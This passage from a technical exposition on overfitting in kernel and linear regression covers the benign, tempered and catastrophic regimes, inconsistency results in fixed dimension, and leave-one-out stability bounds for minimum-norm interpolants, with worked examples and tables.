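Few fixed infinite sequences of eigenvalues pass the test. If λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, then r_k is about k/(α − 1). It reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, so the first term never goes to zero. Exponential decay is worse because r_k stays bounded. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), the fit is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, in which case the eigenvalues fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum.

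Even then, the error from fitting noise falls slowly. For these eigenvalues, r_k grows like k ln k, so both terms of that error are proportional to 1/ln n, and going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

The test is much easier to pass when the number of features p grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues studied eigenvalues that fall exponentially, with a small amount ε added to each of the first p, as if each feature contained a little independent noise. They proved that the fit is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. They regard this as the typical way benign overfitting arises.

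The proof assumes that the features are a linear transformation of independent variables whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Bartlett and colleagues point out that neural tangent kernels, which describe very wide neural networks, violate this assumption. Most other kernels do too, because all their features are functions of the same few inputs. Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, relaxed the condition on the tails. They obtained the same rate as for Gaussian data when the inputs have only about log n finite moments and the noise has slightly more than four. They also showed that whether the fit is benign depends on both the eigenvalues and how the true coefficients line up with the eigenvectors, since the interpolant mostly loses any signal along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

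### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Methods can fail the test to very different degrees, so Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, divided them into three classes by their expected test error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the lowest possible value, tempered if it tends to a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it diverges (or, for classification, if it becomes no better than guessing). Copying the nearest neighbour's label is tempered, because the noise in that label always adds σ² to the expected error.

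To classify kernels, they used the approximate formula that Misiakiewicz and Saeed later proved under general conditions, with its learned shares a_j = λ_j/(λ_j + κ), which add up to n. The unlearned signal vanishes as n grows, which leaves a test error of

σ² / ((1/n) Σ a_j(1 − a_j))

For λ_j = j^(−α), replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives Σ a_j = α Σ a_j(1 − a_j). Since Σ a_j = n, the denominator tends to 1/α and the test error tends to ασ².

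*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gave a general rule that Mallinar and colleagues had left open. Under the same formula, the class of overfitting depends only on the limit of k/r_k as k grows.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of k/r_k | Class | Limiting test error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log^β i), β > 1 | 0 | benign | σ² | no well-known kernel |
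| i^(−α), α > 1 | α − 1 | tempered | ασ² | Laplacian, α = 1 + 1/d |
| i^(−log i) or faster | infinite | catastrophic | infinite | Gaussian |

According to the table, fitting noise with a Laplacian kernel adds σ²/d to the error as the sample size grows, which is small in high dimensions. This helps explain why random labels harmed the Laplacian kernel's performance on MNIST so little, although the relevant dimension is that of the set on which the images lie.

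The formula treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables. For the Laplacian kernel in one dimension, this gives the right class of overfitting but the wrong constant. With many training points, the interpolant is almost a straight line between neighbouring labels. At a fraction t of the way along, it weights the two labels by 1 − t and t, and the sum of squared weights averages 2/3. Noise therefore adds ⅔σ² to the error, rather than the σ² given in the table. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) also reports a qualitative difference between how actual kernels overfit and what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

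Mallinar and colleagues tested the classification on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with labels of pure noise, so the correct prediction was always zero. As n grew, the error of a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1 fell towards zero. Without a penalty, the Laplacian kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error diverged. They also constructed kernels with exact power-law eigenvalues and Gaussian eigenfunctions, whose error at 1,024 examples was close to ασ².

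In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel needed more examples before its error started to rise. We can estimate from the eigenvalues how large this effect can be. If they were exactly e^(−i^(2/d)), the ratio k/r_k at k = 1,000,000 would be about 630,000 for d = 2, but only about 0.005 for d = 20. A kernel in the catastrophic class may therefore look benign at every practical sample size.

Their experiments with neural networks gave similar results. They trained large image networks to fit CIFAR-10 exactly, after sorting the pictures into animals and vehicles and flipping some of the labels. As the training set grew, the test error settled above zero, at a level that rose with the amount of label noise. On a two-digit version of SVHN with noisy labels, networks came close to zero test error when training stopped early, but not when it continued to an exact fit. The datasets were at most moderate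 in size, so the limiting errors are extrapolations.

### Why fixed dimension is an obstacle

The first rigorous results for actual kernels at fixed d were for the Laplace kernel. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) assumed an odd number of dimensions, inputs with a density bounded above and below on the unit ball, a smooth nonzero f*, and noise of +1 or −1. They proved that, with probability close to 1, the excess risk is at least a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data doesn't help.

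Their proof covers every bandwidth by treating wide and narrow bumps separately. Neighbouring training inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the bumps are at least that wide, the interpolant cannot change quickly. It differs from f* by exactly 1 at each training input, so it also stays well away from f* on a surrounding ball of volume about 1/n. Together, the n balls fill a constant share of the space. If the bumps are much narrower, the interpolant drops towards zero between the training inputs and misses most of f*.

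Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, extended the result to a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, Laplacian and Cauchy kernels, but only for evenly spaced inputs. With n points around a circle, waves of frequency i, i ± n, i ± 2n and so on agree at every training point, so the data cannot distinguish them. Let G_k be the kernel's strength at frequency k. Their exact formula for the cost of noise is then the average over the n groups of

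σ² Σ G_k² / (Σ G_k)²

where both sums run over the frequencies in one group. The fraction is 1/R for that group, with the same kind of effective rank as in the linear theorem. Noise does little harm only if many frequencies in each group have similar strengths, which requires a very narrow bump. But a kernel that is nearly flat across frequencies also splits f* among them and fits it badly between the points. In their calculations the total error was lowest when the bump was about as wide as the spacing, and it did not go to zero there either.

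The fraction cannot exceed 1, so on an evenly spaced grid noise adds at most σ² to the error, even with a Gaussian kernel. The Gaussian kernel's catastrophic behaviour therefore depends on irregular inputs, some of which are very close together, like the earlier pair with similarity 0.99.

For random inputs, other theorems describe a kernel by its Sobolev space, whose norm measures the size of a function's derivatives up to order s. As Haas and colleagues recount, Buchholz proved in 2022 that kernel interpolation is inconsistent in every fixed dimension d when s lies between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplacian kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, which is in this range when d is at least 3. Haas and colleagues removed the upper limit on s for kernels on a sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, but their result concerns the average over training sets.

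They also showed that the argument does not require an exact fit. Under Buchholz's assumptions, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ² for any function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed percentage and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. This covers gradient descent that stops too late and ridge regression with too small a penalty.

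Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, proved the weaker result that, for a large class of kernels, the error is at least of order n^(−ε) for every ε > 0. This rules out even a rate as slow as n^(−0.01), but it would allow the error to shrink like 1/log n. The main conditions are power-law eigenvalues and a mild form of continuity for the kernel. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, removed the continuity condition and measured the error in norms that also give some weight to roughness. For the kernels that Li and colleagues considered, the error in these norms grows as a power of n, however small the weight. Even if an interpolant's average squared error did go to zero, its spikes would therefore make it a poor estimate of the slope of f*.

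### Consistent interpolation with designed kernels

All the fixed-dimension theorems exclude sharp spikes. A kernel with a single bandwidth either gives spikes that are too wide or loses the smooth part. Haas and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the smooth part and the spikes separate bandwidths, as in the sum K̃ + ρS above. They proved that the minimum-norm interpolant is then consistent in any fixed dimension and for nearly any data distribution, provided that ρ and the width of the spikes shrink suitably as n grows.

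A Laplacian spike must have a width slightly below n^(−2/d). The closest pair among n random points is about n^(−2/d) apart, because there are about n²/2 pairs, so spikes of this width do not overlap. For 1,000 points in a unit square, the theorem's condition gives a width of about 0.00006. A new input would then land within five widths of a training point about 0.03% of the time.

If f* has s derivatives and s > d/2, the excess risk falls like n^(−s/(s + d/2)) times log² n, which is the best possible rate apart from the logarithmic factor. The interpolating predictor matches the rate of ridge regression because its predictions are ridge predictions nearly everywhere, and its parameter ρ needs tuning just as a ridge penalty does. The theorem therefore proves that fitting noise can be harmless in low dimensions, but it gives no reason to prefer an exact fit.

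The sum K̃ + ρS can have the same function space as an ordinary Laplacian kernel, with a norm equivalent to the Laplacian kernel's up to constant factors. The earlier inconsistency theorem still doesn't apply, because those factors grow without limit as the spikes narrow. Two kernels with the same function space can therefore lead to very different test errors.

Haas and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks by adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU activation. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary network fitted the noise with broad swings and predicted badly. The modified network also fitted every label, but its predictions were close to optimal. Keeping only the ReLU part of the trained network removed the spikes and left a smooth function.

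### When the dimension or the bandwidth changes with n

Researchers have also asked how fast the dimension must grow for interpolation with an ordinary kernel to become consistent. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro studied how interpolation with the Gaussian kernel moves between the three classes as d increases with n. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) reports that their results include an example where overfitting is benign and d grows more slowly than any power of n. At fixed d, the interpolant is never consistent, even with a tuned bandwidth, and with enough noise it is often worse than always predicting zero.

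In *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024), Zhang, Lu and Lin let n grow like d^a for a fixed exponent a. According to the review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), they found that the interpolant is consistent when a lies between whole numbers, as long as f* has some smoothness relative to the kernel, but inconsistent when a is a whole number. Whole numbers are the thresholds for successive degrees, so the peaks there do not fade as d grows.

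A consistent interpolant doesn't always converge at the best possible rate. For each such a, the interpolant achieves that rate for targets up to a critical smoothness. For smoother targets it is still consistent but converges more slowly than the best methods, because fitting the noise adds the same error for every f*. Smoother targets are easier to learn, so other methods can push their error below that level while the interpolant cannot.

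### A peak at the threshold and the error far beyond it

Whether the error peaks at the interpolation threshold does not determine whether it approaches the optimum far beyond it, and all four combinations are possible. With equal-variance Gaussian features, the expected error is infinite when the number of features p equals the sample size n, and when p is much larger than n the fit is no better than predicting zero. With n = 100, one feature of variance 1 and m weaker features sharing a total variance of 10, the expected error is again infinite when there are 100 features in total, but at m = 10,000 the noise adds only 2% of σ² to the error. A Laplacian kernel in fixed dimension has smoothly decaying eigenvalues and no peak, but its excess risk never goes to zero. A well-tuned sum of a smooth kernel and a spike has no peak, and its excess risk does go to zero.

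The theorem on effective ranks gives little information about the peak. When the tail has too few directions, it guarantees only that the excess risk is at least some constant times σ². This bound holds both at the peak and for equal-variance features at p = 2n, where noise adds about σ². Mallinar and colleagues classify both regression at p = n and the Gaussian kernel as catastrophic. Adding features removes the problem for regression at p = n, whereas adding data makes it worse for a Gaussian kernel in low dimensions.

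The random-feature sweep on MNIST kept the number of images fixed, so it could show a peak but could not distinguish benign from tempered overfitting. To distinguish them, an experiment has to increase the size of the training set while keeping the share of wrong labels fixed. When Belkin, Ma and Mandal did this with a Gaussian kernel, the harm from fitting noise hardly changed from 3,000 images upwards, which is consistent with tempered overfitting over that range.

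## What stability means and what it proves for regularised kernel methods

The theorems on benign overfitting depend on the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole input distribution, which are unknown in practice. An older, simpler approach is to ask how much the learned function changes when we remove one training example and fit again. If it barely changes, it cannot depend heavily on the noise in any single label, so its training error should be close to its test error. This idea gives a short proof that ridge regression predicts well, but it proves much less for interpolants.

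### From classes of functions to single examples

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by measuring how rich a class of functions is, as the earlier argument did with the fat-shattering dimension. A common measure for classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

This approach fails for the nearest-neighbour rule, which can produce any labelling of any set of distinct points and so has infinite VC dimension. Rogers and Wagner found another way to analyse such rules in 1978, as Bousquet and Elisseeff recount in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). Removing one of n examples changes the prediction at a random new input only if that example was the nearest one, which has probability 1/n. This implies that the rule's leave-one-out error is usually close to its test error.

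Bousquet and Elisseeff extended the idea to many other methods. They treat a learning method as a map from training sets to functions and study how sensitive that map is to changes in the training set. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) stress that stability is a property of the learning rule, not of the class of functions. Two rules that choose different interpolants from the same kernel space can therefore differ in stability, even though any measure of the space's richness is the same for both.

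### Two definitions

Let f̂ be the function learned from all n examples and f̂_{−i} the one learned without example z_i = (x_i, y_i). Let V(f, z) be the loss of f at z, here the squared error. A method has uniform stability β if

|V(f̂, z) − V(f̂_{−i}, z)| ≤ β for every training set, every i and every z

So no single removal may change the loss anywhere by more than β, even for the most awkward dataset. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, use a much weaker requirement, cross-validation leave-one-out stability, or CVloo stability. In the form that averages over training sets, it is

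E[V(f̂_{−i}, z_i) − V(f̂, z_i)] ≤ β_CV for every i

This is the expected rise in the loss on a training example when we remove that example and refit. In both definitions a smaller number means a more stable method. (The wording in the literature can confuse. The preprint by Rangamani and colleagues has a title ending in "minimizes stability", and the later version's title ends in "maximizes stability", but both mean that β_CV gets smaller.)

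Under the nearest-neighbour rule, removing an example almost never changes the prediction at a random new input, but it always changes the prediction at the example's own input, from y_i to a neighbour's label. With noisy labels and many examples, the squared error there rises from 0 to about 2σ², so β_CV stays near 2σ² however large n becomes. A large β_CV therefore does not mean that the function changes much elsewhere.

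### The excess-risk lemma

CVloo stability bounds the excess risk. Let R(f) be the test error of f and R̂(f) its average loss on the n training examples. If f̂ minimises R̂ over a class H, then the expected excess risk of the model trained on n − 1 examples, relative to the best function in H, is at most β_CV. Rangamani and colleagues prove this in three steps.

- The function f̂_{−i} was fitted without z_i, so z_i is a fresh test case for it, and E V(f̂_{−i}, z_i) = E R(f̂_{−i}).
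- The examples come from the same distribution and the method ignores their order, so the expected loss of f̂ is the same on each of them. Hence E V(f̂, z_i) = E R̂(f̂).
- For any fixed f in H, R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f). Averaging over training sets gives E R̂(f̂) ≤ R(f), so E R̂(f̂) is at most the lowest test error in H.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an identity:

E[V(f̂_{−i}, z_i) − V(f̂, z_i)] = E R(f̂_{−i}) − E R̂(f̂)

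The third line implies that the right-hand side is at least the expected excess risk of f̂_{−i}. The proof uses no property of kernels, norms or eigenvalues.

The identity also shows that the lemma's bound exceeds the true excess risk by the best attainable test error minus the training error. We can calculate this difference for the Gaussian linear model with n = 200, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, using the earlier exact formulas and the expected training error of least squares, which is σ²(1 − p/n) for p < n.

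| Features p | Training error, 200 examples | Excess risk, 199 examples | CVloo stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 220 | 0 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 400 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

With 10 features, the bound is about twice the excess risk, and both go to zero as n grows. From the interpolation threshold onwards, the bound is too large by exactly σ².

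The lemma concerns the model trained on n − 1 examples. The missing example usually makes little difference, but it matters at the peak. With p = 201, removing one of 200 examples reduces the expected excess risk from infinity to about 199. Rangamani and colleagues also prove a version in which a fresh example replaces the removed one. This version bounds the risk of the model trained on all n examples.

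### The ridge penalty makes a method stable

For ridge regression, Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the uniform stability directly. Their objective averages the squared errors, so λ here corresponds to a penalty of nλ on the summed errors:

J(f) = (1/n) Σ V(f, z_j) + λ‖f‖²

Let J_{−i} be the same objective without the term for z_i, still divided by n, and let D = ‖f̂ − f̂_{−i}‖. The loss is convex and the penalty adds curvature, so J is at least λD² higher at f̂_{−i} than at its own minimiser f̂. Likewise, J_{−i} is at least λD² higher at f̂ than at f̂_{−i}. When we add these two inequalities, every term except the one for z_i cancels:

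2λD² ≤ (1/n) [V(f̂_{−i}, z_i) − V(f̂, z_i)]

Suppose that K(x, x) ≤ κ² everywhere and that the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the prediction. Two functions at distance D in norm differ by at most κD at any input, so the right-hand side is at most LκD/n. Hence D ≤ Lκ/(2λn), and the loss at any point changes by at most

β = L²κ²/(2λn)

If labels and predictions both lie between 0 and B, then L = 2B and β = 2κ²B²/(λn). But ridge predictions can fall outside the range of the labels. Comparing f̂ with the zero function shows only that the predictions are at most κB/√λ in absolute value, and with this weaker limit the bound grows like 1/(λ²n) as λ shrinks.

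If n = 1,000, the kernel is Gaussian (so κ = 1), and labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, then with λ = 0.1, removing one example changes the squared error at any point by at most 0.02. With λ = 0.001, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the squared error cannot exceed 1.

A small β is not enough for good prediction, since a method that always predicts zero is perfectly stable. Ridge regression does not minimise the training error, so the lemma needs a correction for the penalty. The expected training error is at most R(f*) + λ‖f*‖², which gives

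excess risk ≤ λ‖f*‖² + 2κ²B²/(λn)

If ‖f*‖ = 1, the bound is 0.12 for λ = 0.1 and just over 2 for λ = 0.001. It is lowest, at about 0.09, near λ = 0.045. The best λ is proportional to 1/√n, and with this choice the bound also falls like 1/√n. This proves that ridge regression is consistent when f* lies in the kernel's space, without any assumption about eigenvalues.

These are bounds on averages over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

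R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where M is the largest possible loss. In the example with λ = 0.1, M = 1 and 95% confidence, the terms after the training error add up to about 3.2, so this version is useless there. With λ = 1 they come to 0.35.

The ridge bound diverges as λ → 0, but this does not prove that the fit becomes unstable. The proof uses only the explicit penalty to keep f̂ and f̂_{−i} close. It does not use the built-in ridge of about 0.72 that the kernel matrix of e^t has in high dimensions, even at λ = 0. The bound also has to cover every possible training set, including those with nearly identical inputs and opposite labels.

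Bousquet and Elisseeff did not expect their method to work without a penalty. They write that there is no hope of good bounds for algorithms that only minimise training error, because it is far too optimistic compared with the leave-one-out error. To be stable in their sense, an algorithm has to accept a significant number of training errors.

### Stability, consistency and learnability

Mukherjee and colleagues proved that leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for consistency in methods that minimise training error over a fixed class. The loss must be bounded, and β_CV must go to zero as n grows. *Stable Foundations for Learning* (Poggio, 2020) states that the equivalence requires β_CV to go to zero for every data distribution.

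The lemma gives one direction, since the excess risk vanishes if β_CV does. For the converse, suppose the method is consistent for every distribution. In classification and regression, this requires training error to converge to test error for all functions in the class at once. The training error of f̂ and the test error of f̂_{−i} then approach the same value, so their difference, β_CV, goes to zero.

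*On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rubinstein and Simma, 2010) cites a related result by Kutin and Niyogi that, in this setting, cross-validation stability for all distributions is equivalent to finite VC dimension, which limits the richness of the function class.

A method can be consistent for a single distribution even if its training error doesn't approach its test error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which the learner picks a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1 on any number outside the set. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, every finite set has a test error of 1, so every method is trivially consistent. But a method that picks exactly the training numbers has zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error stays at 1 however many training numbers it sees.

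They also studied learning problems more general than classification and regression, where minimising training error can fail although another method succeeds. In one of their problems, the learner must find the centre of a cloud of points in a space with infinitely many coordinates, but sees only about half of each point's coordinates, chosen at random. Suppose all the points lie at the origin. However many examples the learner sees, some coordinate is hidden in all of them. A guess at distance 1 along that coordinate has zero training loss, but its expected loss on a new example is ½. Adding a small term to the loss can make a bad guess the only minimiser of the training loss. Adding a penalty λ‖h‖² on the guess h, with λ of order 1/√n, solves this and every other problem with a bounded domain and a convex loss of limited slope.

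They call a problem learnable if some rule's excess risk goes to zero at a rate that holds for all distributions. Their general theorem is that a problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some rule is stable when one example is replaced and has a training error that approaches the minimum as n grows. The theorem guarantees that a stable rule exists, but not that every successful rule is stable, and they construct an unstable rule that is consistent for every distribution.

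### What changes when the training error is zero

An interpolant has V(f̂, z_i) = 0 for every training example, so its CVloo stability is

E[V(f̂_{−i}, z_i)] = E(y_i − f̂_{−i}(x_i))² = E R(f̂_{−i})

This is the expected leave-one-out error, which equals the expected test error of the model trained on n − 1 examples. With noisy labels it cannot fall below σ². The lemma still holds, but it now bounds the excess risk only by the test error, and that bound is true of any predictor.

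The lemma therefore cannot show when overfitting is benign. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, the CVloo stability is above σ², although fitting the noise raises the test error by only about 2% of σ². Benign overfitting is still consistent with the classical equivalence, because it occurs only for particular distributions, often with a number of features that grows with n.

Poggio conjectured that CVloo stability could explain both the classical regime and interpolation, including the double-descent curve. The memo's claim that minimising CVloo stability minimises the expected error is correct for interpolants, but only because the two quantities are the same. So describing the peak in test error as a peak in instability does not yet explain it.

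The identity is still useful for comparing interpolants of the same data. They all have zero training error and the same noise in the test labels, so any difference in their CVloo stability is a difference in expected excess risk. If we could show that one rule for choosing an interpolant has the smallest leave-one-out error, that rule would also give the best predictor. The CVloo column in the table falls from 11.4 to 4.5 between p = 220 and p = 400 and then rises to 5.6, exactly matching the changes in excess risk. A stability argument can therefore show how the error varies with γ, even though the stability itself never approaches zero.

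Unlike CVloo stability, stability at new inputs can go to zero for an interpolant of noisy labels, as the nearest-neighbour rule shows. When it does, the leave-one-out error reliably estimates the test error. For losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the mean squared difference between the two errors by 1/(2n) plus three times the average change in loss at a new input. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 examples, this bound is at most 0.0035, which means a typical difference of no more than six percentage points.

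El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, also measure changes at new inputs. They prove that such a network is stable if part of it is stable and the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one. But they assume that a network with bounded weights can fit the labels, however many there are, which limits how much noise the labels can contain.

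To learn something new about an interpolant's test error, we have to bound its leave-one-out error by a quantity that does not already include that error. Rangamani and colleagues bound it using the size of the labels and the smallest singular value of the training features.

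## The stability bound for kernel interpolants and the condition number

The smallest singular value of a data matrix depends strongly on the matrix's shape. Poggio, Kur and Banburski pointed out in *Double descent in the condition number* (2020) that a random matrix with n rows and p columns has its largest condition number when n = p. This was already known, but the plot of the condition number looks just like a double-descent curve. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio then tried to use this resemblance to explain test error.

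### Random matrices are worst conditioned when square

Let the rows of X be n training inputs with p independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero singular values of a large X lie between about |√n − √p| and √n + √p, so

condition number of X ≈ (√γ + 1) / |√γ − 1|

The formula gives a condition number of 3 at γ = 4, 5.8 at γ = 2 and 42 at γ = 1.1. At γ = 1 it gives infinity, though an actual 200 by 200 Gaussian matrix typically has a condition number of around 700. The condition number of the kernel matrix K = XXᵀ is the square of these values.

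When we solve Xw = y, the condition number of X limits how much larger the relative error in w can be than the relative error in y. Poggio and colleagues concluded that when there are about as many equations as unknowns, it is better to add unknowns.

Good conditioning does not guarantee good prediction, because the condition number does not depend on the signal. In the earlier Gaussian example with 200 training inputs, increasing the number of features from 100 to 2,000 lowers the condition number from 5.8 to 1.9 but raises the excess risk from 1.01 to 4.61.

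### The theorem and its proof

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio bounded the CVloo stability of interpolants in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020). They published a revised version, with a simpler and more general proof, as *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution maximizes stability* (2023).

Write the feature vectors Φ(x_i) as the rows of X, so that K = XXᵀ, and write each function as f(x) = w·Φ(x). Suppose that no label exceeds M in absolute value and no feature vector is longer than κ. The proof starts by bounding the change in loss by the change in the function. For any two predictions a and a′,

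|(y − a)² − (y − a′)²| ≤ (2|y| + |a| + |a′|) |a − a′|

Two functions at distance D in norm differ by at most κD at any input, so a small D means a small change in loss. Because an interpolant f̂ fits z_i exactly, the rise in loss at z_i is (f̂(x_i) − f̂_{−i}(x_i))², which is at most κ²‖f̂ − f̂_{−i}‖².

Next we need to know how the solution changes when we remove example i. Rangamani and colleagues replace row i of X with zeros and use a formula that Carl Meyer published in 1973 for the pseudoinverse of a matrix after such a change. The result has a simple geometric meaning. Let u be column i of X†. This vector is orthogonal to the features of every other training example, and its inner product with Φ(x_i) is 1. The minimum-norm solution without example i is

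w_{−i} = w − (u·w / ‖u‖²) u

Removing an example therefore removes the component of w along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The part removed cannot be longer than w itself, and w = X†y, so

‖w − w_{−i}‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ‖X†‖ ‖y‖

Here ‖X†‖ is 1/s, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of X. Putting the steps together, the CVloo stability of the minimum-norm interpolant is at most the expected value of κ²‖y‖²/s². (The published theorem, which also covers the first, more general bound on the loss, has the form C₁E[β] + C₂E[β²] with β = ‖X†‖‖y‖.)

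Every other interpolant has the form X†y + (I − X†X)v, where the matrix I − X†X keeps only the part of v orthogonal to all the training features. If the full fit uses the vector v and the refitted one uses v_{−i}, the triangle inequality gives

β = ‖X†‖‖y‖ + 2‖v − v_{−i}‖ + ‖v_{−i}‖

This is smallest when v and v_{−i} are both zero, which is the minimum-norm solution.

In the two-point example from the section on exact calculations, the bound on w − w_{−i} is nearly tight for one choice of labels and loose for another. The inputs are (1, 0) and (cos 0.1, sin 0.1). With labels 1 and −1, the solution is (1, −19.98). Removing the second example changes it to (1, 0), a change of length 19.98, and the bound is 20.01. With labels 1 and 1, removing the second example moves the solution by only 0.05, but the bound is still 20.01. The bound depends on the labels only through the length of the label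 vector, so it must also hold for label vectors that lie entirely along the singular vector of X with the smallest singular value.

### Minimum norm and test error

Both versions of the paper claim in their introductions that the minimum-norm solution has the best test error of all interpolants. The theorem does not prove this, because it shows only that the minimum-norm solution has the smallest upper bound.

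The paper's simulation, described earlier, gives a counterexample. With 200 noiseless examples y = Xw in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum-norm solution captures about 20% of the squared length of w, and its expected test error is the remaining 80%. Adding the missing part, (I − X†X)w, gives w itself, which also fits the data and has zero test error. If we also set v_{−i} = w, the refitted solution is w, so the CVloo stability is zero. But β is ‖w‖ higher than for the minimum-norm solution. Minimising the bound on this dataset therefore selects an interpolant with worse stability and test error than w.

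Rangamani and colleagues saw the error rise in every case because they moved away from the minimum-norm solution in directions unrelated to w. With 800 dimensions to move in, a random direction is almost orthogonal to the missing part of w, so moving a distance t adds about t² to the error. In their plots, the test error climbs to about 70,000, while the CVloo stability reaches only about 5,000. The two should nearly coincide for interpolants, so the refitted models presumably differed from the original ones in more than the missing example.

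The revised paper qualifies the claim. A footnote limits it to cases where no additional information is available, for instance about the data, and a later passage says that we cannot expect the minimum-norm solution always to have the lowest expected error. For better interpolants, the paper refers to *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression* (Oravkin and Rebeschini, 2021).

Oravkin and Rebeschini asked which interpolant is best on average if the learner knows the covariance Σ of the features, the signal-to-noise ratio and the typical distribution of w, but neither w nor the noise. They considered only interpolants that depend linearly on the labels. Their formula is equivalent to computing the ridge estimate with the best penalty and adding a correction that fits the remaining errors. Among all such corrections, it uses the one that changes predictions at new inputs least on average.

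If the features all have variance 1 and w is equally likely to point in any direction, the formula reduces to the minimum-norm interpolant. The simulation meets both conditions, so minimum norm is the best available choice there.

When the features have unequal variances, the minimum-norm interpolant can be arbitrarily worse than the best interpolant. Oravkin and Rebeschini take twice as many features as examples, half with variance 1 and half with a small variance ρ. The number of strong features then equals the number of examples, so these features are at their own interpolation threshold. Noise adds about σ²/(2√ρ) to the error of the minimum-norm interpolant. With ρ = 0.0001 and r² = σ² = 1, this is about 50, while the best interpolant has an excess risk of at most about 1.25. In simulations with 3,000 examples, they estimated Σ and the signal-to-noise ratio from the training data alone,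 and the resulting interpolant performed almost as well as the one using the true values.

### How large the bound is

For linear kernels, Rangamani and colleagues give the limit of ‖X†‖²‖y‖² as n and p grow in proportion. In terms of γ = p/n, and for labels with variance 1, it is

1/(√γ − 1)²

If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the exact excess risk is the variance term 1/(γ − 1). The limit is larger than this by a factor of (√γ + 1)/(√γ − 1), which is the condition number of X. Close to the threshold, the limit grows like 4/(γ − 1)², while the true risk grows like 1/(γ − 1).

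The limit also leaves out κ². The theorem describes C₁ and C₂ as absolute constants that do not depend on n or the dimension, but in the proof they depend on κ, and an input with p coordinates of variance 1 has a squared length of about p. Rescaling the inputs to length 1 does not help, because it shrinks the singular values by the same factor. The last column of the table includes the missing factor for n = 200.

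| γ | Exact noise variance | Published limit | Bound including κ², n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 420 | 92,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.8 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 800 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 430 |

The full bound is p/(√γ − 1)², which exceeds n at every γ. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1 in this example, so the bound is never informative. The bound also grows with the amount of data. With 2,000 examples and γ = 2, it is about 23,000, although the noise variance is still 1.

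At γ = 2 and n = 200, the true CVloo stability is about 2, so the bound is more than a thousand times too large. Most of the excess comes from treating the part of w removed with an example as if it were all of w. On average, that part has about 1% of w's squared length, which accounts for a factor of 100, and this factor grows in proportion to n. Assuming that the labels lie entirely along the weakest direction contributes another factor of 5.8. Treating the change in w as parallel to Φ(x_i) contributes the last factor of 2.

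The revised paper concedes that "it is reasonable to be skeptical of its quantitative values" and puts more weight on the qualitative link between norm and stability. But exact formulas for the linear model were already available, including in work the paper cites.

Outside that model, the bound can diverge while the error stays small. For the Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − x′|) with 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 1/2,000 and the condition number is about 1.5 million. If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the bound is about two million, since κ = 1, and it grows like n². But the excess risk stays at about ⅔ as n grows, as in the earlier one-dimensional calculation. A diverging upper bound therefore doesn't prove that the error diverges. The error does diverge at the threshold of the linear model, but we know this from the exact calculation.

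### Simulations with kernels

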